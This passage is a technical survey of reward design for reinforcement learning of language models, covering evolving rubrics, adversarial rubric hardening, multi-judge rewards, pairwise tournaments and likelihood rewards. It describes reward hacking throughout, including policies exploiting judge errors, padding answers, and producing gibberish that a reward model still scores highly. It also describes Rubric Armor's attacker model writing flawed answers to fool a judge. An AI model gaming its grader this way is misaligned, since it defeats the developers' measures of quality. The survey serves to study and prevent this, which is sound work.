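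Replacing criteria doesn't always work. In about 3,300 such revisions, the new criteria produced different scores 78% of the time. Some of the new criteria exposed a weakness and came up unchanged in the second pass through the data. About a quarter of these had saturated again.

When scores are nearly but not exactly tied, a developer can keep the criterion and widen the gaps between the scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does this for tasks that involve images. If three answers all pass a criterion with scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, the method changes the scores to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Like GRPO's normalization, this magnifies scoring errors as well as real differences.

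Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,400 script requests. GPT-5.4 then graded scripts for 596 other requests on twelve fixed measures, such as causal logic and pacing. The scores below for trained models are averages over four runs.

| Rubric during training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, written for each request | 72.0 |
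| Fixed, shared by all requests for one type of video | 72.8 |
| RARE, new criteria reward desired qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, both kinds of new criteria | 74.6 |
| RARE, new criteria penalize observed flaws | 75.8 |

RARE's headline gain of 3.8 points is over the weaker of the two fixed rubrics, and its gain over the shared rubric is 3.0. Tian and colleagues also tested an adaptation of the evolving rubrics from the research agent DR Tulu. This adaptation scored 70.4, so changing the criteria doesn't always help.

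Gunjal and colleagues suggested that their pitfall criteria were ineffective because a policy's mistakes are hard to predict. The success of flaw-based criteria fits this explanation, since GPT-5.4 had access to the policy's actual mistakes.

GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and also graded the final scripts, so part of the gain could reflect its own preferences. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the script from RARE in 38 pairs and the script from training with fixed per-request rubrics in 13. This supports the result, although no professional screenwriters took part in any of the comparisons. RARE also scored slightly higher than fixed rubrics on two general writing tests graded by models with no role in training, 8.34 to 8.26 out of 10 and 4.26 to 4.15 out of 5, with one run each.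 In the script experiments, RARE needed 7.8% more model calls than training with fixed per-request rubrics.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RARE can react to a fault only once it appears in the rollouts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults before training begins. One language model, the attacker, tries to write a seriously defective response that still gets full marks from the judge. If it succeeds and a separate quality check confirms the defect, another step revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

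In the simplest example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The response gets full marks under the original rubric, which checks only the name, but not under the revised rubric, which also checks the continent.

Yang and colleagues first measured how often a rubric gives the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics written directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% after the attacks. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was only 71.7%, and on two of the nine test sets it was lower than with the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that unconfirmed defects led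 to criteria that penalize good answers.

They then trained three small policies on 2,000 user prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the final grader. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | Best competing method | After attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
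| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The improvement over the original rubrics is clear for the smallest policy, but the lead over the best competitor is at most 1.5 points. These scores don't measure exploitation during training. Yang and colleagues treat the gains in scores adjusted for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

The extra model calls happen before training. A round with a successful attack and repair needs at least six calls, so seven such rounds need at least 42 for one prompt. With 16 rollouts per prompt and one judge call per rollout, grading one pass through the training data takes 16 calls per prompt, so the seven rounds take more than two and a half times as many.

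### Rewarding agreement between judges

Better criteria don't help much if the judge misapplies them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model against five judges. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Training on the average of two judges' ratings, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307, between the scores from training with each alone.

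Their method, called RaRE (unrelated to RARE), also uses each judge's confidence. Each judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 5. The method computes the average rating E and the variance V from the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating, and gives the judge a weight of 1/(1 + V).

Suppose one judge assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5. Its average is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its weight 0.92. Another judge is split evenly between 2 and 4, so its average is 3, its variance 1 and its weight 0.5. The weighted average is 3.71, which is closer to the more confident judge's average than the unweighted 3.55 is. The reward is the weighted average divided by 5, or 0.74.

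If the two averages differ by more than a threshold (1.2 points in the medical runs), the method replaces the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the group's remaining rollouts. This makes the rollout's advantage zero, so it doesn't contribute to the update.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.339. Adding the disagreement rule raised the score to 0.364. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the same combination scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. That difference is not statistically significant over five runs.

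The HealthBench gain is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The trained model scored 0.330 when they ignored 5% of rollouts, 0.314 when they ignored none, and only 0.273 when they ignored 2%. There is no obvious reason why ignoring so few rollouts would lower the score that much, so differences between training runs may be larger than the 0.025 gain over the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini was also both a training judge and the final grader, though the ensemble still came first when they had GLM-5.3-Flash grade the answers again. Using two judges doubles the number of gradings, and confidence weighting works only with models whose probabilities are available.

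### Introducing criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, each older one has a weight of 0.125. This weighting strongly rewards the policy for learning the new criterion and still gives it some reward for meeting the old ones.

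The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each criterion, it compares every pair of rollouts, and a rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A rollout that beats two of three others gets 0.67. A criterion can't saturate, because every comparison has a winner even when all the answers are good. But when two answers are equally good, the judge's choice between them adds noise to the reward.

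Using a model to judge its own answers assumes that it can recognize a better story than it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 models choose the best of several of their own stories. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen stories above single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B model.

They then trained the 4B model on short fiction. On FictionBench, a story-writing test graded by GPT-5.2, its stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a version trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. The fixed-rubric version levelled off within a few hundred steps, while their model kept improving past 1,000. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On another writing test, it scored only slightly higher than the fixed-rubric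 version, 80.9 to 80.3.

Motwani and colleagues report improvements over the original model of 14.6% on the full HealthBench set and 25.4% on its physician-consensus part. The consensus result is encouraging because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum cut the score on physician-consensus criteria by more than half.

These comparisons change both the schedule and the scoring method, so they don't show how much the schedule contributed. Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation. Eight rollouts require 28 comparisons for each criterion, or 140 per prompt with five criteria.

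### Judge errors and missing criteria

The table compares the methods on the two faults behind most rubric hacking and shows whether the final grader had a role in training.

| Method | Wrong verdicts by the judge | Faults missing from the rubric | Grader of the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Makes them less reliable to exploit | Not addressed | A stronger judge with no role in training |
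| RARE | Not addressed | Adds faults seen in current rollouts | The model that wrote the new criteria, plus a small human study |
| RubricArmor | Reduces some through clearer criteria | Adds faults the attacker finds | A larger relative of the judge used to build the rubrics |
| Two judges | Reduces those on which the judges differ | Mostly not addressed | One of the training judges, then an outside model |
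| Rubric Curriculum RL | May cancel credit that both answers wrongly receive | Not addressed | An outside model and human readers |

The independent grader for Rubric Dropout still used rubrics, so it could miss false claims or padding that no criterion mentioned. The human comparisons of stories and scripts are better evidence of overall quality, but they cover only creative writing.

Fixing one fault can leave the other in place or make it worse. If RARE's judge wrongly gives every rollout credit for explaining a partial bicarbonate dose, the criterion looks saturated and GPT-5.4 may replace it, even though no answer has met it. With two judges, if only one detects that an answer recommends the dangerous full dose, their ratings may differ so much that the update excludes the answer and the policy gets no penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could exclude cases in which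 only one judge detects a safety problem.

Judges can also share a bias. Liu and colleagues report answer lengths for four of their single-judge runs, and in all four the average answer grew to between 1.9 and 2.9 times its original length. Combining such judges wouldn't remove a shared preference for longer answers.

When a criterion has a checkable value, a program can do part of the judge's work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. This method could check the recommended bicarbonate dose, but not whether the explanation makes sense.

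### Comparing scores and supervising the rubric writer

A changing rubric makes the training reward hard to interpret. In the ghost-story example, the average reward fell from 0.67 to 0.50 even though the scripts were the same. Under Rubric Curriculum RL, a group's average share of wins stays at one half no matter how good the answers get.

In Rubric Dropout, the judge still grades every criterion, so the developer can record the full-rubric score at every step and use the reduced score only for the update. RARE keeps the number of criteria and their maximum points constant, so scores stay on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same score can mean different things at different steps. RARE therefore compares policies on fixed measures. It also tests a periodic version of the method, which revises the shared rubric, by continuing training from the same checkpoint once with the old criteria and once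 with the revised ones. After 20 steps, the policy trained with the revised criteria was 0.79 points ahead on the fixed measures. RubricArmor avoids the problem of scores changing meaning because its rubric stays the same once training starts.

The influence of the model that writes the criteria is harder to control. GPT-5.4 writes RARE's new criteria, and no person approves them. Tian and colleagues limit each revision to three saturated criteria and keep their share of the total points fixed. But the rubrics have only three to eight criteria, so one revision could replace an entire short rubric. Each prompt also came up only twice during training, too few times to show whether the criteria would drift over many revisions.

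RubricArmor uses the same language model as attacker, quality check, repairer and reviewer. If the model mistakes a safe dose for a defect, it can write that error into the rubric and then approve the change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the quality check can enter the rubric, and they call for stronger ways to confirm defects. Because their rubrics are finished before training, a doctor could review a sample of the medical ones first.

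## Ranking answers against each other

A judge that grades answers one at a time has to place each on an absolute scale, such as 1 to 10. This becomes harder during training, because the policy's answers to a prompt grow more alike. Several methods therefore have the judge compare the answers to a prompt with one another, and derive the reward from the resulting order.

### Discriminative collapse

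Early in training, a judge might give four rollouts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Later it might give four better ones 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85. GRPO's normalization gives both groups the same advantages.

An error of 0.02 hardly matters in the first group. In the second group, suppose the judge scores the worst answer 0.02 too high and the best one 0.02 too low. The rewards become 0.84, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.83, and the advantages become 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the update reinforces the worst answer and discourages the best. If every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the worst answer outscores the best about 14% of the time, and a given pair of neighbouring answers is ranked in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

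In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this discriminative collapse. They had a judge score the same rollouts repeatedly and found that its scores for one rollout varied about as much as its scores across different rollouts in the group. They show this for only one prompt, so it isn't clear how common the problem is. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives some independent support. When all the rollouts in a group received the same reward, it was almost always because they all met every criterion. The spread of rewards also shrank in the remaining groups.

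### Comparing two answers in both orders

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Two travel plans might each get 8 out of 10 when graded separately, but a judge comparing them can see that one leaves ten minutes to change trains and the other leaves an hour.

The order of the answers can affect the verdict, which is called position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs and counted how often swapping the answers failed to reverse the verdict. The rates were 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, found that eight judges had an average error of 31% and the best had an error of 24%.

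Which position a judge favours depends on the model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders, it picked the second 91% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second in nearly every such case, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 64%. In another experiment, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first answer about 60% of the time.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose answer A deserves 7.0 and answer B 6.5, but the judge adds a point to whichever comes second. With A first, B wins by 7.5 to 7.0. With B first, A wins by 8.0 to 6.5. The totals are 15.0 for A and 14.0 for B, so the bonus cancels out. ArenaRL has its judge score both answers in each order, then adds up each answer's two scores.

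If the judge only names a winner, a strong position bias can change the verdict when the two answers swap places, and the comparison then counts as a tie. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) leaves tied answers out of the update. This avoids training on the bias, but a judge as inconsistent as Llama 3 8B would leave little to train on.

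*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are less worrying than they look, because they fall mostly on close pairs, which matter least for recovering a ranking. This argument applies better to comparing finished models than to training with GRPO, because late in training most pairs are close and the update depends on their order.

### Five kinds of tournament

Comparing every pair gets expensive as groups grow, so Zhang and colleagues tried five ways to rank a group:

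- In a round robin, every rollout meets every other, and its score is the share of comparisons it wins.
- In anchor-based ranking, the policy writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and the judge compares each of the other rollouts with it.
- Seeded single elimination first uses the anchor comparisons to estimate an order. It then runs a knockout in which the first seed meets the last, the second meets the second-last, and so on. Rollouts that lose in the same round are ordered by their average scores.
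- Double elimination starts from random pairings and removes a rollout after two losses.
- A Swiss tournament repeatedly pairs rollouts with the same record and eliminates none of them.

Seeding matters because a good answer can otherwise meet a better one too early. In a random knockout with eight rollouts, the best two meet in the first round one time in seven, which leaves the second-best answer in the bottom half. Accurate seeds keep the two apart until the final.

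Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each tournament, using groups of eight rollouts, and measured how often its travel plans beat reference plans from stronger models. They didn't directly measure how accurately each tournament ranked the rollouts.

| Ranking method | Comparisons for eight rollouts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4% |
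| Anchor-based | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The paper gives the number of matches in a Swiss tournament as N log N, which would be 24 for eight answers, but three rounds of four matches make 12. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

Seeded single elimination did nearly as well as the round robin with half the comparisons. The test had only 250 prompts, so a win rate near 32% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, which is larger than the differences among the top three methods. The round robin was meant to be the upper bound, but it did worse than seeded single elimination on two of the five kinds of travel task.

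### From a rank to a reward

ArenaRL numbers the rollouts from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst and sets

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

With eight rollouts, the rewards are 1, 0.86, 0.71 and so on down to 0. In every group, GRPO then gives the top four rollouts the same advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and gives the bottom four those values with a minus sign.

For the four rollouts scored from 0.82 to 0.85, the formula gives the same advantages that GRPO computed from the scores. Turning scores into ranks therefore doesn't strengthen the signal when the scores are evenly spaced. Any benefit has to come from the judge ordering the answers more accurately when it sees them together.

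### ArenaRL's results

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning, deep research (searching the web and writing a report) and other long-form writing. They compared seeded single elimination with pointwise scoring under GRPO and under GSPO, a variant that limits changes in the probability of the whole response rather than of each token. Qwen3-Max judged the answers during training. For travel and research, Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared each policy's output with a reference, and the table averages their win rates. Language models also graded the writing tests.

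| | Before | GRPO | GSPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 17.2% | 41.8% |
| Research, win rate among valid answers | 16.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research, share of valid answers | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 80.3 |

The research win rates exclude prompts where the policy hit its length limit before finishing an answer, so GRPO's 25.2% comes from only 17 of the 100 test prompts. If unfinished answers counted as losses, GRPO would win about 4% of the time and ArenaRL about 64%.

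These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but ranking may not explain all of them. ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO read only the answer. Either the ranking or the extra input could have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The baseline may also have been unusually weak, since GRPO brought no improvement in travel planning, although pointwise rewards have improved policies in many other experiments.

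ArenaRL also needed more judge calls. The travel and writing runs had 16 rollouts per prompt, and ranking them takes 30 comparisons, or 60 judge calls, compared with 16 calls to score each rollout once. The travel win rate rose with group size, from 20.8% for groups of two to 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16.

Since Qwen3-Max supplied the rewards and half of the final verdicts, some of the gain may reflect its preferences. Human evaluators agreed with the language models' verdicts 73.9% of the time, so its preferences probably don't explain most of the gain. Alibaba, where most of the researchers work, also tested the method on its map service, Amap. The "core business metric" for open-ended planning rose from 69% to 80%, but the paper doesn't define that metric.

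### Changing only the reward

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and varied only how the judge's verdicts were converted into rewards. The judge, rubrics, data and number of rollouts stayed the same.

One method runs a knockout tournament and gives a rollout one point for every win. With eight rollouts, one tournament gives 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, so half the group is tied at the bottom. Repeating the tournament with new random pairings separates these rollouts. The method then rescales the total points to between 0 and 1.

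The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, after 600 training steps. The training judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and the second judge, from the newer Qwen3 family, had no role in training.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | Score, training judge | Score, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
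| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 35.5 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 38.6 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 43.1 |

(Pointwise methods that grade each criterion separately need more than eight calls.) Under the second judge, every policy trained on comparisons beat every policy trained on separate scores. The pointwise policy that the training judge scored highest, at 42.8, got 24.2 from the second judge, the lowest score of all the trained policies. It had probably learned preferences specific to the training judge.

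The best number of knockouts is much less certain. Three scored best with the training judge and nearly worst with the second. Each result comes from one training run, and choosing the best of several settings exaggerates the gain. After 1,100 steps, a pointwise method that normalizes each criterion separately reached 50.7, about the same as comparing all pairs (50.6), while the tournament variants ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. On HealthBench Professional, another medical test, the comparison methods scored between 51.1 and 52.5 and the pointwise ones between 48.2 and 50.6. Comparisons seem to help when nothing else changes, but by less than ArenaRL's results suggest.

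### Comparing with a random rollout

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses less compute by picking one rollout from the group at random and comparing the others with it. A rollout gets an advantage of 1 if it beats this reference and −1 if it doesn't, with no further normalization. If the reference is the fifth best of 16, the best rollout and the fourth best both get 1, so a single update doesn't distinguish between them.

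Averaged over many random choices of reference, the rewards recover the finer ranking of the answers. An answer that would beat 12 of the other 15 gets 1 with a probability of 0.8 and −1 with a probability of 0.2, averaging 0.6. In general, the average is twice the win rate minus 1, so the scheme approximates a round robin with 15 comparisons instead of 120, though with much more noise. An unusually good or bad reference would give nearly every rollout the same advantage, so the method drops a group of 16 when 13 or more of its results agree.

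The judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes principles and a critique before it scores the two answers. It initially favoured whichever answer came second. After Jia and colleagues trained it on pairs in both orders, it favoured the first and second answers almost equally often.

*Writing-Zero* compared this set-up with GRPO training against a conventional reward model. The reward model predicted human preferences more accurately, at 64.7% on creative writing against 57.5% for the pairwise judge, but it produced the worse policy. Training the base model against the reward model eventually produced gibberish, which still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public writing test. The policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 8.29 on WritingBench but beat the reward model's policy by 3.84 to 2.83 on the company's own test. Its answers were also 31% shorter and contained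 86% less text praising or justifying themselves.

Another reward model graded the company's test, although that model's scores had agreed well with human ratings. In a human evaluation of policies trained from an already fine-tuned model, people preferred the pairwise policy on 28 prompts and the policy trained with the reward model on 18, and saw no difference on 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be chance. The two set-ups also differ in more than pairwise judging, since only one of the judges wrote a critique.

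### A winner in every group

Ranking discards absolute quality. If all eight answers to the bicarbonate question recommend the dangerous full dose, the best-written one still gets an advantage of 1.53. A pointwise reward that gives zero to any answer recommending that dose would score all eight the same, so GRPO would make no update.

Reinforcing the least bad answer is sometimes useful. Zhang and colleagues also started one run from a model that scored 0 on a travel-search task, and the model reached 71% after 160 steps. The top-ranked answers early in that run must have been poor, but reinforcing them moved the model toward a working answer. In the bicarbonate case, though, a better-written explanation of the full dose is no closer to safe advice.

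Ranking also produces preferences between equally good answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time when grading them separately, but called a tie only 2–7% of the time when comparing them. Training on such comparisons would push the model being trained toward features unrelated to the instructions.

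As with Rubric Curriculum RL, the average training reward under ArenaRL's formula is always 0.5, so developers have to measure progress with separate tests.

### Preferences that run in circles

Unlike numerical scores, pairwise verdicts may not put answers in a consistent order. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports such inconsistencies on 4–8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and on 21–23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models that wrote the answers were similar in ability, which is also usual within a GRPO group.

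A knockout tournament hides cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because whichever answer skips the first round wins. If C skips it, for example, A beats B and then loses to C. A round robin gives each answer one win, so all three get the same reward and have no effect on the update, which is the sensible outcome.

Anchor-based ranking has a related weakness, because the order can depend on the anchor. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of language models changed with the model used as the fixed opponent. A round robin combined with the Bradley–Terry model agreed better with human rankings. But they averaged results over hundreds of prompts and found no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in the averages. GRPO ranks single answers to one prompt, so it can't remove cycles by averaging over prompts.

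### Biases in every comparison

Comparing each pair of answers in both orders cancels position bias, but a preference for long or confident answers remains in both orders and every round. Repeating the tournament only makes the effect of that preference more consistent.

Comparing answers directly may even strengthen a judge's stylistic preferences. Tripathi and colleagues took the losing answer in each pair and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. Separate scores are less sensitive to small differences of any kind, which could explain part of the gap. But when an answer that broke its formatting instructions was made to sound assertive, separate scoring still detected the fault about as reliably, while pairwise judging became much less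 accurate.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) also found that comparing answers side by side increases judges' preference for verbosity and an authoritative tone. To counter this, Jeong and colleagues have the judge analyse each answer on its own before comparing the two.

Both studies tested verdicts on existing answers, not policies trained on those verdicts. The *Writing-Zero* policy became less wordy than its pointwise counterpart, so pairwise judging doesn't always lead to more padding, even if it is more easily distracted. Developers can also correct for length. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, for example, gives the largest reward to the shortest winning answer.

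### When to score answers separately

Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute (pointwise) scores for tasks such as following instructions or giving correct answers. Pointwise scoring is also better when many rollouts are equally good, or when an unacceptable answer should never earn a positive advantage. However, it is still subject to order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering material in the rubric changed which answer came top for 21–38% of prompts, even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested.

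Scoring answers separately is also faster. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training with a single knockout tournament took five times as long as pointwise training, even though it used one fewer judge call per prompt. Each call had to cover two long reports, and later rounds had to wait for earlier ones.

Early in training, when answers differ widely, separate scores may be good enough. A developer can check by scoring some groups several times and comparing how much the scores vary for one rollout with how much they vary between rollouts. If the two are similar, averaging repeated scores is a simple alternative to a tournament. Scoring each of eight rollouts four times takes 32 calls and halves the random error if the errors are independent. A seeded single-elimination tournament that judges each pair in both orders takes 28 calls, each covering two answers. Neither Zhang and colleagues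 nor Yang and colleagues compared their tournaments with averaged scores, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from comparing answers and how much from additional judging.

The two approaches can also work together. For the bicarbonate question, the judge could rank only the answers that pass a gate on the dose.

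## Reference answers and checkable claims

A gate on the bicarbonate dose compares answers with a safe dose, which a reference answer supplies. References can also be cheap. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write about 60,000 of them for around $40. But an open-ended prompt has other good answers, and a reward built on one reference may count them as mistakes. How often this happens depends on how the reward uses the reference.

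### Showing the reference to a judge

The most direct method is to put the reference answer in the judge's prompt, which worked better than an unguided rating in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Shi and colleagues studied how the judge should use the reference. They had 11 open models judge pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had picked the better answer, using references written by GPT-4o. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

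Without a reference, the judges agreed with the human choices 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt and 73.7% with a more detailed one. Two existing prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on using it reached 74.0% and 74.8%. A prompt that told the judge to pick the answer more similar to the reference reached 77.7%. The best result, 79.1%, came from telling the judge to check facts against the reference and to treat it as an example of following the instruction well.

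Weak judges gained the most from seeing a reference answer. With the detailed prompts, the reference raised Llama 3 8B's score from 72.3% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. A reference probably supplies knowledge that a small model lacks and a large one already has.

A judge can accept a good answer that differs from the reference, but the best prompt tells it to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. If the reference for the fever question left out the signs that call for urgent care, an answer could lose for including them. Average agreement with human choices doesn't show how often such errors occur.

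Shi and colleagues then trained two models in two stages. They first trained each model to imitate the DeepSeek-V3 references. Each model then wrote five answers per prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, using the reference. Finally, they used DPO to train the model to prefer its best answer to its worst. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the best and worst answers. AE is length-adjusted AlpacaEval, and AH is Arena-Hard.

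| Training | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then self-judging without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a trained reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

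Self-judging accounts for most of the improvement over imitation, and the reference adds another 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. Simple word overlap did much worse than a judge, as one would expect if many good answers use different words.

References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still helped the Llama model, adding 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. References helped most with coding and mathematics. For the Qwen model, they helped less with creative tasks, where good answers vary most. The experiment used one round of DPO on answers sampled beforehand, so it provides little evidence about whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge over a long training run.

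### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the reference

Likelihood rewards need no judge. The policy first writes its reasoning. A program then puts the reference where the policy's own answer would go, and the policy's probabilities show how likely it was to write the reference after that reasoning. The usual measure is the log-probability, which adds up over the reference's tokens:

ln π(reference | prompt, reasoning) = Σ ln π(token | prompt, reasoning, earlier reference tokens)

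*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the sum of the reference tokens' log-probabilities as a reward. Suppose the reference is "150 over four hours" and, for simplicity, has three tokens. After reasoning that explains the danger of a full correction, the policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole reference has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02. After reasoning that stops at the formula, the policy gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the probability is 0.072 and the log-probability is −2.63. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning that explains the danger.

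In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm, in a method called VeriFree. If the reference is the only correct answer, this gives the same reward on average as a right-or-wrong check. In the example, a check would score 36% of the answers sampled after the first piece of reasoning as 1 and the rest as 0, while VeriFree always gives that reasoning 0.36. This makes the reward less noisy, and computing it takes one pass through the model without generating an answer.

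An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, before training and 67.2% after being trained this way. It scored 65.9% when trained instead with a verifier model that compared its answers with the references. During training, the average probability of the reference correlated with test accuracy at 0.82.

Multiplying token probabilities makes the reward sensitive to single words. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares a reference whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one at 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, though the small difference in the first token might reflect only the choice of a synonym. *RLPR* instead averages the token probabilities, which gives 0.54 and 0.55. It then subtracts the average that the reference gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction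 alone would make no difference under GRPO, but the cut-off at zero does, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the reference less likely.

This reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6. Yu and colleagues obtained 49.4 with VeriFree, and a model trained with a separate verifier model scored 52.0.

### What happens with long references

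These results come from questions with short answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only training examples whose reference had fewer than seven tokens. A 200-token reference with an average probability of about 0.8 per token has a total probability of around 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If better reasoning raises the probability of each token to 0.82, the whole reference becomes more than 100 times as likely, but its probability is still only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The difference is easier to see in the logarithm, which rises from −44.6 to −39.7.

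*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long answers, one of general instructions and one of written proofs. Probability rewards stopped working on the long answers, whose probabilities are all close to zero. The algorithm in these runs subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so such small differences in reward produce almost no update. Log-probability was the only reward that worked on all four sets.

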